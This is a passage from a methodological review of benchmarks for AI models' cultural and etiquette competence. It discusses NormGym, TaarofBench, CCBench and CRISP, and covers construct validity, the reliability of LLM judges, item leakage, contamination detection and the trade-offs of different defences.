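Li and colleagues expect that agents will enter communities whose norms are local, unwritten and often arbitrary. No general principle would tell a newcomer that the Awá use only dark feathers, or that residents of a particular care home queue along the left wall. To learn such rules, an agent needs the skill that NormGym tests. Real sanctions are also usually harder to interpret than a red cross, so a model that can't connect the cross with the bottom door is unlikely to connect a client's sudden coolness with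 a joke it made five minutes earlier.

Liu and colleagues provide a little direct evidence from 15 real norms that they reversed and stripped of all signs of a particular culture. For example, "Pay respect to seniors in all situations" became a rule about paying respect to children. Without notes, Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.42, far below its average of 0.13 on the real norms. With notes, it reached −0.03, so the same method helped with both real and invented norms. But 15 scenarios are very few, and the low starting score suggests that the model's existing knowledge got in the way. Reversed norms partly test whether a model can abandon what it knows, which visitors to a real country rarely need to do.

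Existing knowledge is also the main reason to doubt that NormGym predicts how well a model will follow real customs abroad. Real customs are connected, and people use the ones they know to guess the others. Someone who has learned that Iranians decline a first offer of coffee will suspect that the same applies to lunch. NormGym's norms give a newcomer no basis for such guesses. A model could do badly on them and still behave well in Tehran, because it has read a lot about taarof.

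A model could also do well in NormGym but fail to learn the norms of a real place like Tehran. An Iranian boss whose employee accepts coffee straight away will probably just pour it, and any disapproval may come later, through a third person, or never. Real norms also have exceptions, and people in the same community disagree about them, whereas in NormGym one fixed rule applies to everyone. A real newcomer can ask a colleague what went wrong, which is often the quickest way to learn, but the newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait.

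A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. It suggests that a model will struggle in communities it hasn't read about, where it must rely mostly on observation. A high score would show that it can learn from sanctions that are public, immediate and consistent, but many real sanctions aren't. A better check would be to test the same models on NormGym and on the records of a real community that formed after their training ended, such as a new online forum with its own etiquette, and see whether the models that learn fastest in one also learn fastest in the other.

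## What the scores can and cannot show

The ten main evaluations differ in which of the five steps to a correct action they cover. The table labels these steps notice (that culture matters), infer (the context), recall (the norm), decide (whether it applies) and act (which includes hedging and asking).

| Evaluation | Steps tested | What the prompt leaves out | Who decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
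| CulturalBench | Recall | Nothing | At least four of five local people |
| DRInQ | Infer (a speaker's point, in English) | What the speaker means | At least four of five people |
| NormAd | Recall, decide | The rule, in two of three versions | An online etiquette guide that GPT-4 turned into stories |
| TaarofBench | Notice, recall, decide, act | The custom, but not the country | Academic references and five native reviewers |
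| LocQA | Infer, recall, act | The country | Two annotators per language |
| CAPRI | Infer, recall, act | The country, in all but one version | The country's standard units |
| CCBench | Notice, infer, decide, act | The user's culture and which norms they keep | Random assignment, then GPT-5.2 |
| CASA | Notice, recall, decide, act | The custom, but not the country | GPT-4o, with checks by native speakers |
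| CultureConverse | All five | The user's identity and the taboos | GPT-5 mini, using Wikipedia and a list of taboos |
| NormGym | Act, after learning the norm by observation | The norm | A program |

CultureConverse has the widest coverage, testing all five steps, but its results are the least certain because a language model wrote the criteria for success and a poor score could come from a failure at any step. NormGym's program identifies violations without error, but the norms it enforces exist only in NormGym.

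### Questions to put to a score

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains construct validity with an imaginary test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. But if the psychologist says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it might measure academic ambition. The psychologist then has to show, for instance, that the scores match friends' ratings of how tense a student is and have little to do with career goals. The interpretation of the score needs defending, and the evidence can support it more or less strongly.

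GPT-4o replied appropriately in at most 42% of TaarofBench's English scenarios that call for taarof, but its score rose by 33 points when the prompts were in Persian. Interpreting the low English score as ignorance of taarof would therefore be mostly wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply the same reasoning to computer systems. One of their examples is American software that chose patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, and the software underestimated how ill they were. Their framework amounts to a set of questions:

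- Does the score stay the same when nothing relevant has changed?
- Does the test cover the whole ability?
- Could something else explain the score?
- Does it agree with other measures of the same ability?
- Does it predict anything outside the test?
- What happens when people act on it?

The value surveys often give unstable results, since rewording an instruction can change a model's answers. TaarofBench is stable enough to be useful but covers only one custom. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* compares it to tests built entirely from a language's proverbs.

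On CCBench, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-397B scored 0.109 when it had the user's past conversations but only 0.009 when it had a list of the user's norms. The low score reflects the model's failure to finish answering more than its ability to respect customs. Varadarajan and colleagues note that with extra context, the model failed to answer in half of all cases because it reasoned at length and never finished.

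CCBench and CultureConverse both hide a user's culture in a conversation, so models that do well on one should do well on the other. This can't be confirmed from the published results because no model was tested on both. There is even less evidence about real users. Researchers could gather some by having Iranians use several models for their everyday messages and checking whether they prefer the ones that score well on TaarofBench.

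Developers may also train models to raise a score. Cronbach and Meehl suggest that if coaching improves pupils' test results but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of ability. In the CultureLens experiments, training models to resist false statements similarly raised their scores but also made them more likely to ignore people's requests.

Many benchmark developers don't address these questions. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review recommends measuring the parts of a composite ability separately,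 which is the reason to split cultural competence into steps.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that weaknesses compound when an automated evaluation has several stages. Suppose, for illustration, that the scenario is accurate, the simulated user is realistic and the judge is right, each 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three work in only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of conversations. In CultureConverse, GPT-5 mini handles every stage, so the errors probably aren't independent. If it writes a mistaken taboo into a scenario, it is unlikely to catch the mistake when it judges the conversation.

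### Countries standing in for cultures

Most of these tests treat a country as a culture, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) calls the country a "practical proxy" and points out that an evaluator could just as well choose a broader culture, such as Western culture, or a small subculture.

Cronbach and Meehl give a reason to distrust a test whose scores match group labels too closely. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a test of attitudes towards the church, but some people attend without enthusiasm, and some who approve of the church don't attend. If the scores separated the two groups perfectly, the test would be measuring attendance rather than attitudes. Similarly, if an answer key assigns one custom to every Indonesian, a model can get full marks by repeating a national stereotype.

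Tan and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing ten countries into 58 identities. GPT-5 mini's scores differ by 0.165 points between identities and are lower for some minorities, such as Tamil Hindus in Southeast Asia. National averages would have hidden these differences. The gap is small on a five-point scale, and it could come from the scenarios, since Tan and colleagues warn that scenario quality varies more for minority communities. Even these narrower labels may not fit an individual, since a Malaysian Chinese father in his forties may not care about the seventh lunar month. CCBench goes further by giving each user a separate set of norms, but it assigns them at random.

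Another solution is to test only what is uniform within a country. LocQA mostly uses laws and similar facts, and CAPRI uses units of measurement, so few people would dispute the answers. But a temperature in Fahrenheit is unlikely to offend a user in France, so a CAPRI score is good evidence of whether a model adapts to a user's country but weak evidence of how it would handle greetings or gifts, where mistakes can offend.

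### When members of a culture disagree

Where a custom varies, the answer key may not match what people do. In TaarofBench, the 11 native speakers' replies matched the expected behaviour about 85% of the time overall, but Sadr and colleagues report that the speakers agreed with each other 88.5% of the time. They could agree with each other more often than with the key only if, in some scenarios, most of them gave a reply that the key counts as wrong. The figures imply that this happened in at least two of the 30 scenarios.

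Eleven native speakers are too few to overturn an answer key based on 15 reference works. But their score of 81.8% on scenarios that call for taarof is a more sensible target than 100%. When evaluators report human agreement with the key, readers can see at what score further gains stop meaning much.

CulturalBench and DRInQ avoid the problem by discarding questions on which people disagree. LocQA instead accepts the answer of any country where people speak the question's language. Ceron and colleagues also allow for more than one good reply. Their judge accepts American rules if the reply either labels them as American or tells the user to check the local rules. The second condition is generous, because a model could pass by describing American tenancy law in detail and adding "check your local regulations", which wouldn't help a tenant in Leeds much.

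Some disagreements are about what the test should measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another who includes suppressed hostility. The same evidence could convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that disagreements over fairness formulas are often about values.

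"Culturally appropriate" is ambiguous. TaarofBench's answer key follows etiquette references, while CCBench's follows what the individual user wants. A model that always deferred to the user might do well on CCBench and badly on TaarofBench. Adding annotators wouldn't resolve this conflict, so the developers have to say which meaning they intend.

They should also say whose judgement the answer key represents. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that only eight gave details such as their annotators' origin, ethnicity or education. Recruiting people from the culture is the obvious remedy, but how recently they lived there can matter. CAPRI's annotators had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the previous 15 years, but most now live in Britain or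 the United States. They will probably still know whether the country uses Celsius, but someone who left Seoul a decade ago may no longer know how young Koreans address their managers.

### Should an AI follow human etiquette?

In TaarofBench's coffee scenario, the model plays an Iranian employee whose boss offers a drink, a situation that wouldn't arise between a user and a chatbot. The score measures whether a model can produce what an Iranian would say, which is useful for drafting a message or advising a visitor, but not how Iranians want the chatbot itself to behave. If a user writes "Your Persian is better than mine", they might want the assistant to play down the compliment, or they might find that absurd coming from a machine.

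Cheng and colleagues distinguish human–human norms, which govern how people treat each other, from human–AI norms, which govern how a model treats its user. A model needs to know human–human norms to give good advice. Restaurant manners are only human–human norms, but a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth or relationships uninvited is also a human–AI norm. Research that Cheng and colleagues cite suggests that people relax some norms with machines, such as returning favours, and may expect more deference from an AI than from a person. These expectations also differ between cultures.

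To test models on both kinds of norm, Cheng and colleagues wrote 40 prompts for each norm, varying the user's purpose, the situation and whether the prompt named the country. Some prompts were controls to which the norm didn't apply. One LLM judge selected the relevant norms and another looked for violations. These are the violation rates for three models from 2025 or earlier:

| | Human–human, country unnamed | Human–human, country named | Human–AI, country unnamed | Human–AI, country named |
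|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country helped only Gemini, and only with human–human norms. The rates are weak evidence because nobody had checked the judges' ratings against people's. The norms came from NormAd, which describes how people treat each other. The researchers decided which of these norms also apply to an AI. Finding out what users expect would require asking them, ideally in several countries.

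The distinction matters less when a model acts on someone's behalf. If an agent sends a client a blunt email or orders a clock for new parents, the recipient will blame the user, so human etiquette applies in full. It may also apply to robots that share a space with people, like the care-home robot that Li and colleagues use to motivate NormGym. Staff can be annoyed by a robot that blocks the television even if they don't think it's rude.

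### How far to trust the judges

Researchers measure agreement between LLM judges and people in different ways, which makes the numbers hard to compare. One reported figure, 94%, is the share of identical yes-or-no decisions, while another, 90.1%, is the share of scores within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Two people who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

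A fairer comparison subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For TaarofBench, this gives (0.94 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.88. The table assumes random guessing throughout, with yes-or-no decisions for CCBench and LocQA:

| | What the judge decides | Reported agreement with people | Corrected | Corrected, between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
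| TaarofBench | Whether a reply fits a written expectation | 94% of 50 | 0.88 | – |
| LocQA | Which known answers a reply contains | 92% of 80 | 0.84 | – |
| CultureConverse | Scores from 1 to 5 | 90.1% within one point | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| CCBench | Whether advice suits a user's preference | 64% and 62% of 50 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Even these figures overstate the last two judges' reliability, because real scores aren't spread evenly. The conversations used to check CultureConverse's judge mostly scored high, and two raters who gave only 4s and 5s would always be within one point of each other. On CCBench, GPT-5.2's answers met 28.7% of the recommendations when the model had the conversations. If the annotators passed a similar share of their sample, a program that failed every answer would have agreed with them about 71% of the time, more often than the real judge did.

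Some judges also have harder jobs than others. In TaarofBench and LocQA, the judge compares a reply with a written answer. This is mostly reading comprehension, and even the old GPT-4 could do it. The agreement shows that the judge applies the answer key correctly, but not that the key is right. CCBench's judge has to decide whether medical advice suits a particular person, which people often disagree about.

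Small samples add more uncertainty. With 50 replies, an observed 94% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated LocQA's marking with a second judge, GPT-5 mini. The two judges' results correlated at 0.99 for US bias and 0.95 for regional bias, so the choice of judge hardly affected which models looked most biased. But two language models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't replace a comparison with human ratings. Tan and colleagues compared 11 candidate judges, and 165 panels of three, with human ratings. GPT-5 mini matched the human ratings most closely among the single judges and was competitive with the best panels.

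*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats an LLM judge as a measuring instrument and applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to it, which helps in deciding which errors matter. CultureConverse's judge differed from the human consensus by 0.58 points on average, but random errors of that size largely cancel out over 14,610 conversations per model. Its scores also averaged 0.126 points lower than people's. This doesn't affect comparisons between models if the judge is equally strict with all of them. But if it were 0.126 points stricter with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5 mini, that would account for most of GPT-5 mini's 0.17-point lead.

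Uppadhyay and colleagues cite several studies in which LLM judges agreed poorly with people on culturally specific material, especially in languages with little training data. A judge that works well on English replies therefore needs a separate check before it marks Persian ones. Whoever runs that check should also report how often people from the culture agree with each other on the same scale. CAPRI and the main NormGym score avoid the problem by using a program to do the marking, but that works only when the right answer is simple, such as a unit or a forbidden door.

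### Locating the failure with matched versions

A single score can't show which step went wrong, but several versions of the same scenario can. Take CASA's unlucky clock. Each message below ends by asking whether to choose a wall clock or a set of bowls. The percentages are invented, and give how often two imaginary models recommend the bowls across many scenarios of this kind:

| Version | The user writes | Model A | Model B |
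|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | My colleague has just moved and I want to give her a present. | 50% | 92% |
| Cue | My colleague Liwei has just moved to a flat in Chengdu and I want to give her a present. | 55% | 93% |
| Culture named | The same, plus "She is Chinese." | 85% | 95% |
| Norm stated | The same, plus "Clocks are unlucky presents there." | 95% | 97% |
| Norm doesn't apply | I've just moved to a flat in Chengdu and I'm buying something for myself. | 51% | 92% |

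Without a cue, either gift is fine. In the next three versions, the bowls are the better choice, and they are safe even if Liwei doesn't share the superstition.

Model A applies the norm 95% of the time when the user states it. Its score falls by 10 points when it has to recall the norm, and by another 30 when it also has to work out that Liwei is Chinese. It therefore needs to make better use of names and places, and more facts about Chinese customs would help it very little.

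Model B would win by 93% to 55% on a test that used only the version with a cue. But it recommends bowls almost as often when there is no cue and when the user is shopping for themselves, so it seems to prefer bowls, or to avoid clocks, whatever the situation. Only the first and last versions make this visible, just as the scenarios where taarof is out of place expose a model that always performs it.

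Existing tests contain parts of this design. CAPRI has versions with no cue, with cues and with the country named. CCBench has versions with no cue, with cues and with the norms stated, and NormGym also has a version with the norm stated. NormAd and the test by Cheng and colleagues both include controls where the norm doesn't apply, although the audit found that NormAd's country-only version leaves out the rule needed to recognise them. None of these tests combines all five versions.

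"She is Chinese" supplies the culture but also suggests that culture matters, so Model A's 30-point difference between versions could reflect a failure to notice this as much as a failure to infer the culture. CAPRI addresses this by separately asking the model which country the user comes from. If Model A can answer "China" from the version with a cue, it can infer the culture but failed to notice that it mattered.

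An added sentence can also have effects that the researchers didn't intend. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) measured how often a model recommended the emergency room, with and without a sentence placing the user in the United States:

| Language of the prompt | No location | United States stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Hindi | 0.0% | 73.3% |
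| Japanese | 0.0% | 46.7% |

The sentence made little difference in English, which fits a model that already assumes English speakers are American. It made a large difference in the other languages, so the model had probably been assuming another country. If location were the whole explanation, all four languages should end up near the English figure of 40%, but Chinese and Hindi went far beyond it. With 30 replies per condition, chance can't easily explain a gap that wide. Perhaps the model gives different advice to someone it takes for a foreigner in America, or perhaps any mention of a location makes it more cautious. Adding "I am in China" to the Chinese prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because it mentions a location without changing the country the model had probably assumed.

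## How answers leak into tests

A model can also get an answer right for the wrong reason. Suppose a test asks what Lena, who is leaving her job in Hamburg, should do with a wrapped present from her colleagues. According to *CRISP*, the German custom is to open it on the spot. A model might give that answer for any of these reasons:

- The scenario gives the custom away, for instance by saying that everyone is waiting for Lena to unwrap the present. This is item leakage.
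- The model saw this question and its answer in its training data. This is contamination.
- The model read about German manners in its training data.

Item leakage and contamination always make a score less trustworthy. Reading about German manners usually doesn't, because that is how a model is supposed to learn them. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, offer a useful rule. Prior access to information is contamination only if it lets a model get its score by some route other than the ability the test claims to measure. So the effect of already knowing a norm depends on the test:

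| Test | What a model gains from already knowing the norm |
|---|---|
| CulturalBench | The ability being tested |
| TaarofBench, CAPRI | One of several things it needs |
| NormAd, with the rule stated | Very little, since the prompt contains the rule |
| NormGym | The answer |

If NormGym used a custom about farewell presents, a model could follow it without watching anyone, so the model's score would no longer show that it can learn from sanctions.

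### Catching a scenario that gives away its norm

*CRISP*, published in September 2026, has an automated check for item leakage. GPT-5.5 invents up to three settings for each norm and turns each into a scenario with a question. It then takes on several roles. As the solver, it gets the culture, the scenario and the question but not the norm, and it says what the character should do and which norm is involved. As the verifier, it also gets the norm, and it checks both the scenario and the solver's answer. Fixed rules decide what happens next:

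| The verifier finds | Next step |
|---|---|
| The scenario reveals the norm | Rewrite the scenario |
| The solver chose the wrong action or norm | Rewrite the scenario |
| The action and norm are right, but the evidence or reasoning is weak | The solver tries again, with advice |
| No problems | Keep the scenario |

A scenario that still has problems after five rounds is dropped.

Here is an invented scenario that leaks:

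> On her last day at an office in Hamburg, Lena gets a wrapped present from her team. They gather round her desk, and someone says, "Come on, we want to see your face!" What should she do with the present?

It never states the custom, but the colleague's remark makes the custom unnecessary. The solver would probably say that Lena should open the present, and the verifier should still send the scenario back. A repaired version could be:

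> On her last day at an office in Hamburg, Lena gets a wrapped present from her team. They are all still in the room, and she has an hour before her train. What should she do with the present?

The givers are present, so the custom matters, but nothing in the scene shows whether people open presents immediately or later. Good manners don't determine the answer either. In a similar case from *CRISP*, general-purpose reward models (programs that score answers during training) gave higher scores to thanking everyone warmly and opening the present in private.

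A simple way to check the repair is to move Lena to Jakarta, since Arif and colleagues say the custom in Indonesia is to open presents later. "Open it" will still look right in the leaking version, but a model that knows both customs should change its answer in the repaired one.

The loop treats every solver failure as a flaw in the scenario, but sometimes the scenario is fine and GPT-5.5 lacks knowledge of the custom. Rewriting then tends to add clues until GPT-5.5 can guess the custom, and the only safeguard against too many clues is GPT-5.5's own judgement as verifier. Of the 1,629 norms that entered the process, 1,619 had at least one accepted scenario. Either GPT-5.5 already had knowledge of almost all of them, or the rewriting made some of them guessable. GPT-5.5 also eventually solved every accepted scenario, so the test may leave out the customs about which models have the least knowledge.

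Running the solver without the name of the culture would help to tell these explanations apart. Arif and colleagues did something similar with CultureLens by asking models to choose between two actions:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 75.9% | 87.3% |

The models often picked the documented custom without knowing which country it came from, scoring above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this success is legitimate, because many customs exist in several countries and the models did best on English-speaking countries, whose customs they tend to assume. But a test builder could set aside the questions that models reliably answer correctly without being told the country, because those are weak evidence of whether a model knows that country's customs.

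### Have models seen the test questions?

*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024), the earliest broad check of multilingual tests, found signs of contamination in 45 of 49 combinations of model and dataset. It covered seven datasets and seven open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and compared how well each model predicted the questions in the public file's order and in shuffled orders. The file's order is arbitrary, so a model that predicts it significantly better than shuffled versions has probably trained on the file. This method can't show how much of a dataset a model trained on, or whether that raised its score.

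*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a model can memorize a question without this changing its answer. Uppadhyay and colleagues used a method that depends more on whether memorization affects the answers. They had a language model paraphrase each question nine times and checked whether other models did better on the original wording. For FLORES, a translation dataset that had looked contaminated in all seven of the 2024 models, they found signs of contamination in only 1.2% of model-language combinations. For PAWS-X, a set of paraphrase questions from 2019, the figure was 67.9%.

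Neither study checked a test of cultural norms for contamination. The closest datasets were INCLUDE and MILU, which use regional exam questions and showed almost no contamination (1.0% and 0.0%). Uppadhyay and colleagues included CulturalBench in their audit of 51 benchmarks, but not among the nine datasets they checked for contamination. Nobody seems to have published such a check for CulturalBench, NormAd or BLEnD, so we don't know how much contamination affects their scores. Older and better-known datasets showed the most contamination, and CulturalBench and BLEnD have been public since 2024.

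Developers could settle the question by searching their own training data, but few report doing so. Of 23 recent model releases in the same audit, only three included a contamination analysis, and all three were open-weight models.

Developers may miss leaked test material even when they look for it. One training set for Soofi S, a German and English model, was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, but it also included material from GPQA, a difficult science test. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model's score on GPQA's hardest set rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, in line with its other scores, so the developers suspected nothing. They learned of the problem when outsiders inspected the data.

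### Contamination in another language

Translation makes contamination harder to find. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained models on translated test questions, then tested them in English. After training on a Spanish translation of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 8B's English score rose from 64% to 81%. Training on a French translation of MathQA raised its English score on that test from 42% to 95%.

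A common way to detect leaks is to prompt the model to reproduce the answer options word for word. On MMLU, this method gave a score of 73% for a Llama model trained on the English questions and 10% for the original model. The models trained on translations scored no more than 5%, so they looked less contaminated than the original model, which had received no such training.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found the same problem with Arabic. Training on Arabic translations raised the English MMLU scores of all four models they tested, including Mistral-7B's from 57.7% to 69.0%. A standard detector did no better than chance on any of them. They propose asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model chooses the same answer in all three. Random guessing would produce agreement on (1/4)² = 6.25% of questions.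 For Qwen3 1.7B, agreement rose from 9.0% to 79.9% when its training included half the translated questions. For Mistral, it rose only modestly despite the large gain in score. A model that knows an answer will also choose it in every language, so high agreement suggests contamination but doesn't prove it.

In both studies the researchers caused the contamination on purpose, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice. Tests that exist in several languages are the most exposed. BLEnD asks the same questions in 13 languages, and a leak of its Spanish version could raise scores on its English one. LocQA is better protected because the right answer depends on the language of the question. Memorising that Japan's drinking age is 20 doesn't help a model that gets the question in Indonesian.

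When checking whether a model trained on a cultural test, false alarms may be as big a problem as missed cases. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a detector that scores close to 100% on datasets a model trained on, but can also reach 60% on other datasets if the model trained on similar text. The web is full of advice about tipping and presents. A detector could therefore flag an etiquette test when the model trained only on etiquette advice, which is usually legitimate, and not on the test itself.

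### One guide behind many tests

NormAd, CultureLens and *CultureForest* all take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. Other work then reused NormAd's norms, including NormViz and Cheng and colleagues' test of human–AI norms. Varadarajan and colleagues instead took CCBench's norms from health profiles by a different publisher, Mosaica.

If the Atlas is wrong about a custom, or describes one that only some people keep, the mistake can appear in all of these tests, so good results on three of them confirm less than they seem to. A model that has read the Atlas also has an advantage over one that learned the same customs from thousands of ordinary conversations. Where Peruvians disagree with the Atlas about Peru, the model that repeats the Atlas is marked correct. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination, and keeping the test questions secret does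 nothing to prevent it.

*CRISP* goes further and turns existing tests into training data. It takes 725 norms from NormAd, 177 from FORK (a small test about food customs) and 734 from CulturalBench. To get the CulturalBench norms, *CRISP* gave a language model each question with its correct answer and had it write down the custom. The data is public, so a later model could train on it and learn the answers to hundreds of CulturalBench questions without seeing the questions. That model would know those customs, but CulturalBench uses them as a sample of everyday life in 45 countries and regions, and the model's score would no longer indicate how many other customs it knows.

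### What CRISP's gains show

The CRISP team first had GPT-5.6 Sol score many answers to its scenarios, and trained a small reward model to predict which answers would score higher. They then used this reward model to train other models, along with a second program that rewarded reasoning based on the right norm. They tested the results on NormCompass, their own set of 222 scenarios, and on *CultureForest*'s open-ended questions. These are the scores before and after training, counting only answers in the required format:

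| | NormCompass (1 to 5) | *CultureForest* (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.37 → 3.87 | 56.7 → 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.73 → 4.12 | 60.7 → 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.67 → 3.19 | 47.0 → 57.1 |

The gains are about 10% to 13% of the full scale on NormCompass but 0.3% to 5% on *CultureForest*. The two scales may not be equally sensitive, but Qwen3-8B's large gain on NormCompass and tiny gain on *CultureForest* suggest that much of what it learned was specific to NormCompass.

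NormCompass uses norms that the team kept out of training, so the models can't have memorised its answers from the training scenarios. But GPT-5.5 wrote the training and test scenarios in the same way, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the training scores and judged the test. The models may therefore have partly learned what kind of answer GPT-5.6 Sol rates highly.

*CultureForest* has different scenarios and a different marker, so a gain there is better evidence that the training taught something about culture. It doesn't show whether the models learned a general skill or particular norms, because many of CRISP's training norms come from NormAd, which draws on the same guide as *CultureForest*. Keeping NormCompass's norms out of training doesn't keep out *CultureForest*'s. The team also used only the 1,870 questions about cultures in the training data. Running the other 3,508 would show whether the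 training helps with cultures it didn't cover.

When the team trained Qwen3-4B with a general-purpose reward model instead, its NormCompass score rose from 3.37 to 3.52, but its score on the outside test, *CultureForest*, fell from 56.7 to 24.3. With NormCompass alone, the change would have looked like an improvement.

### What the defences cost

Test builders have several ways to keep answers out of a model's reach:

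| Defence | Test questions in training data | Norms in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Stops it until they get out | No effect |
| Fresh scenarios | Stops it for a while | No effect |
| Canary strings | Helps if developers cooperate | No effect |
| Altered norms | Makes memorised answers wrong | Makes prior knowledge misleading |
| Arbitrary rules | Stops it if the rules are new | Stops it if the rules are new |

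None of these prevents item leakage, since a private scenario can give away its norm as easily as a public one.

**Private questions** are the most obvious defence, but they prevent the people a test describes from checking it. For example, readers can dispute the low score that CultureConverse gave for the advice about *tuak* because Tan and colleagues published the conversation. If the test were secret, people in Borneo could not know that it misrepresented them. The audit of NormAd's "neither" stories also required access to the stories. Questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer.

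As a compromise, the builder can publish the norms and keep the scenarios private. Publishing the norms does little harm if the test allows models to know them, and it lets local people object to a custom they don't recognise. They couldn't check how the scenarios apply the norms, so the builder would also need to show the scenarios to reviewers from the community and publish them once the test is retired.

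**Fresh scenarios** let the test stay public but require constant work, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes of regularly updated tests in general. Local people have to check each new batch, and if a batch happens to be easier, higher scores can look like progress. Builders can limit this problem by testing an old model on both the old and new scenarios. Using a language model to write the scenarios makes them cheaper but also more alike, so models can learn the pattern.

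**Canary strings** are unique sequences of characters that test builders put in their files. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, explain that developers can use them to filter out pages containing a test, and researchers to look for contamination. They take almost no effort to add, but they work only if developers filter for them and the string stays with the text. When someone extracts a custom from a CulturalBench question, as *CRISP* does, a string in the original file wouldn't come with it.

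**Altered norms** reverse a real custom, for example by telling the model that Indonesians open presents immediately. A model can't succeed by repeating its training data, but what it has already learned can interfere, as it seemed to with Liu and colleagues' reversed norms. Leaving out the country's name doesn't fully solve this. Arif and colleagues gave models true norms from countries outside the English-speaking world that contradicted the models' usual answers. The models followed these norms 88% to 92% of the time when the prompt named the country, but only 61% to 67% when it didn't. A model can therefore do badly on an altered norm because the norm is implausible, even if it could learn and apply a plausible one. If the test file ends up in a later model's training data without a clear label, that model may also learn something false about Indonesia.

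**Arbitrary rules**, such as NormGym's ban on leaving by a particular door, don't misrepresent anyone. They are the best protection against models passing the test from prior knowledge, but success with them may not carry over to real customs. They also need replacing once they are published, as NormGym's 50 norms have been, because future models could be trained on them.
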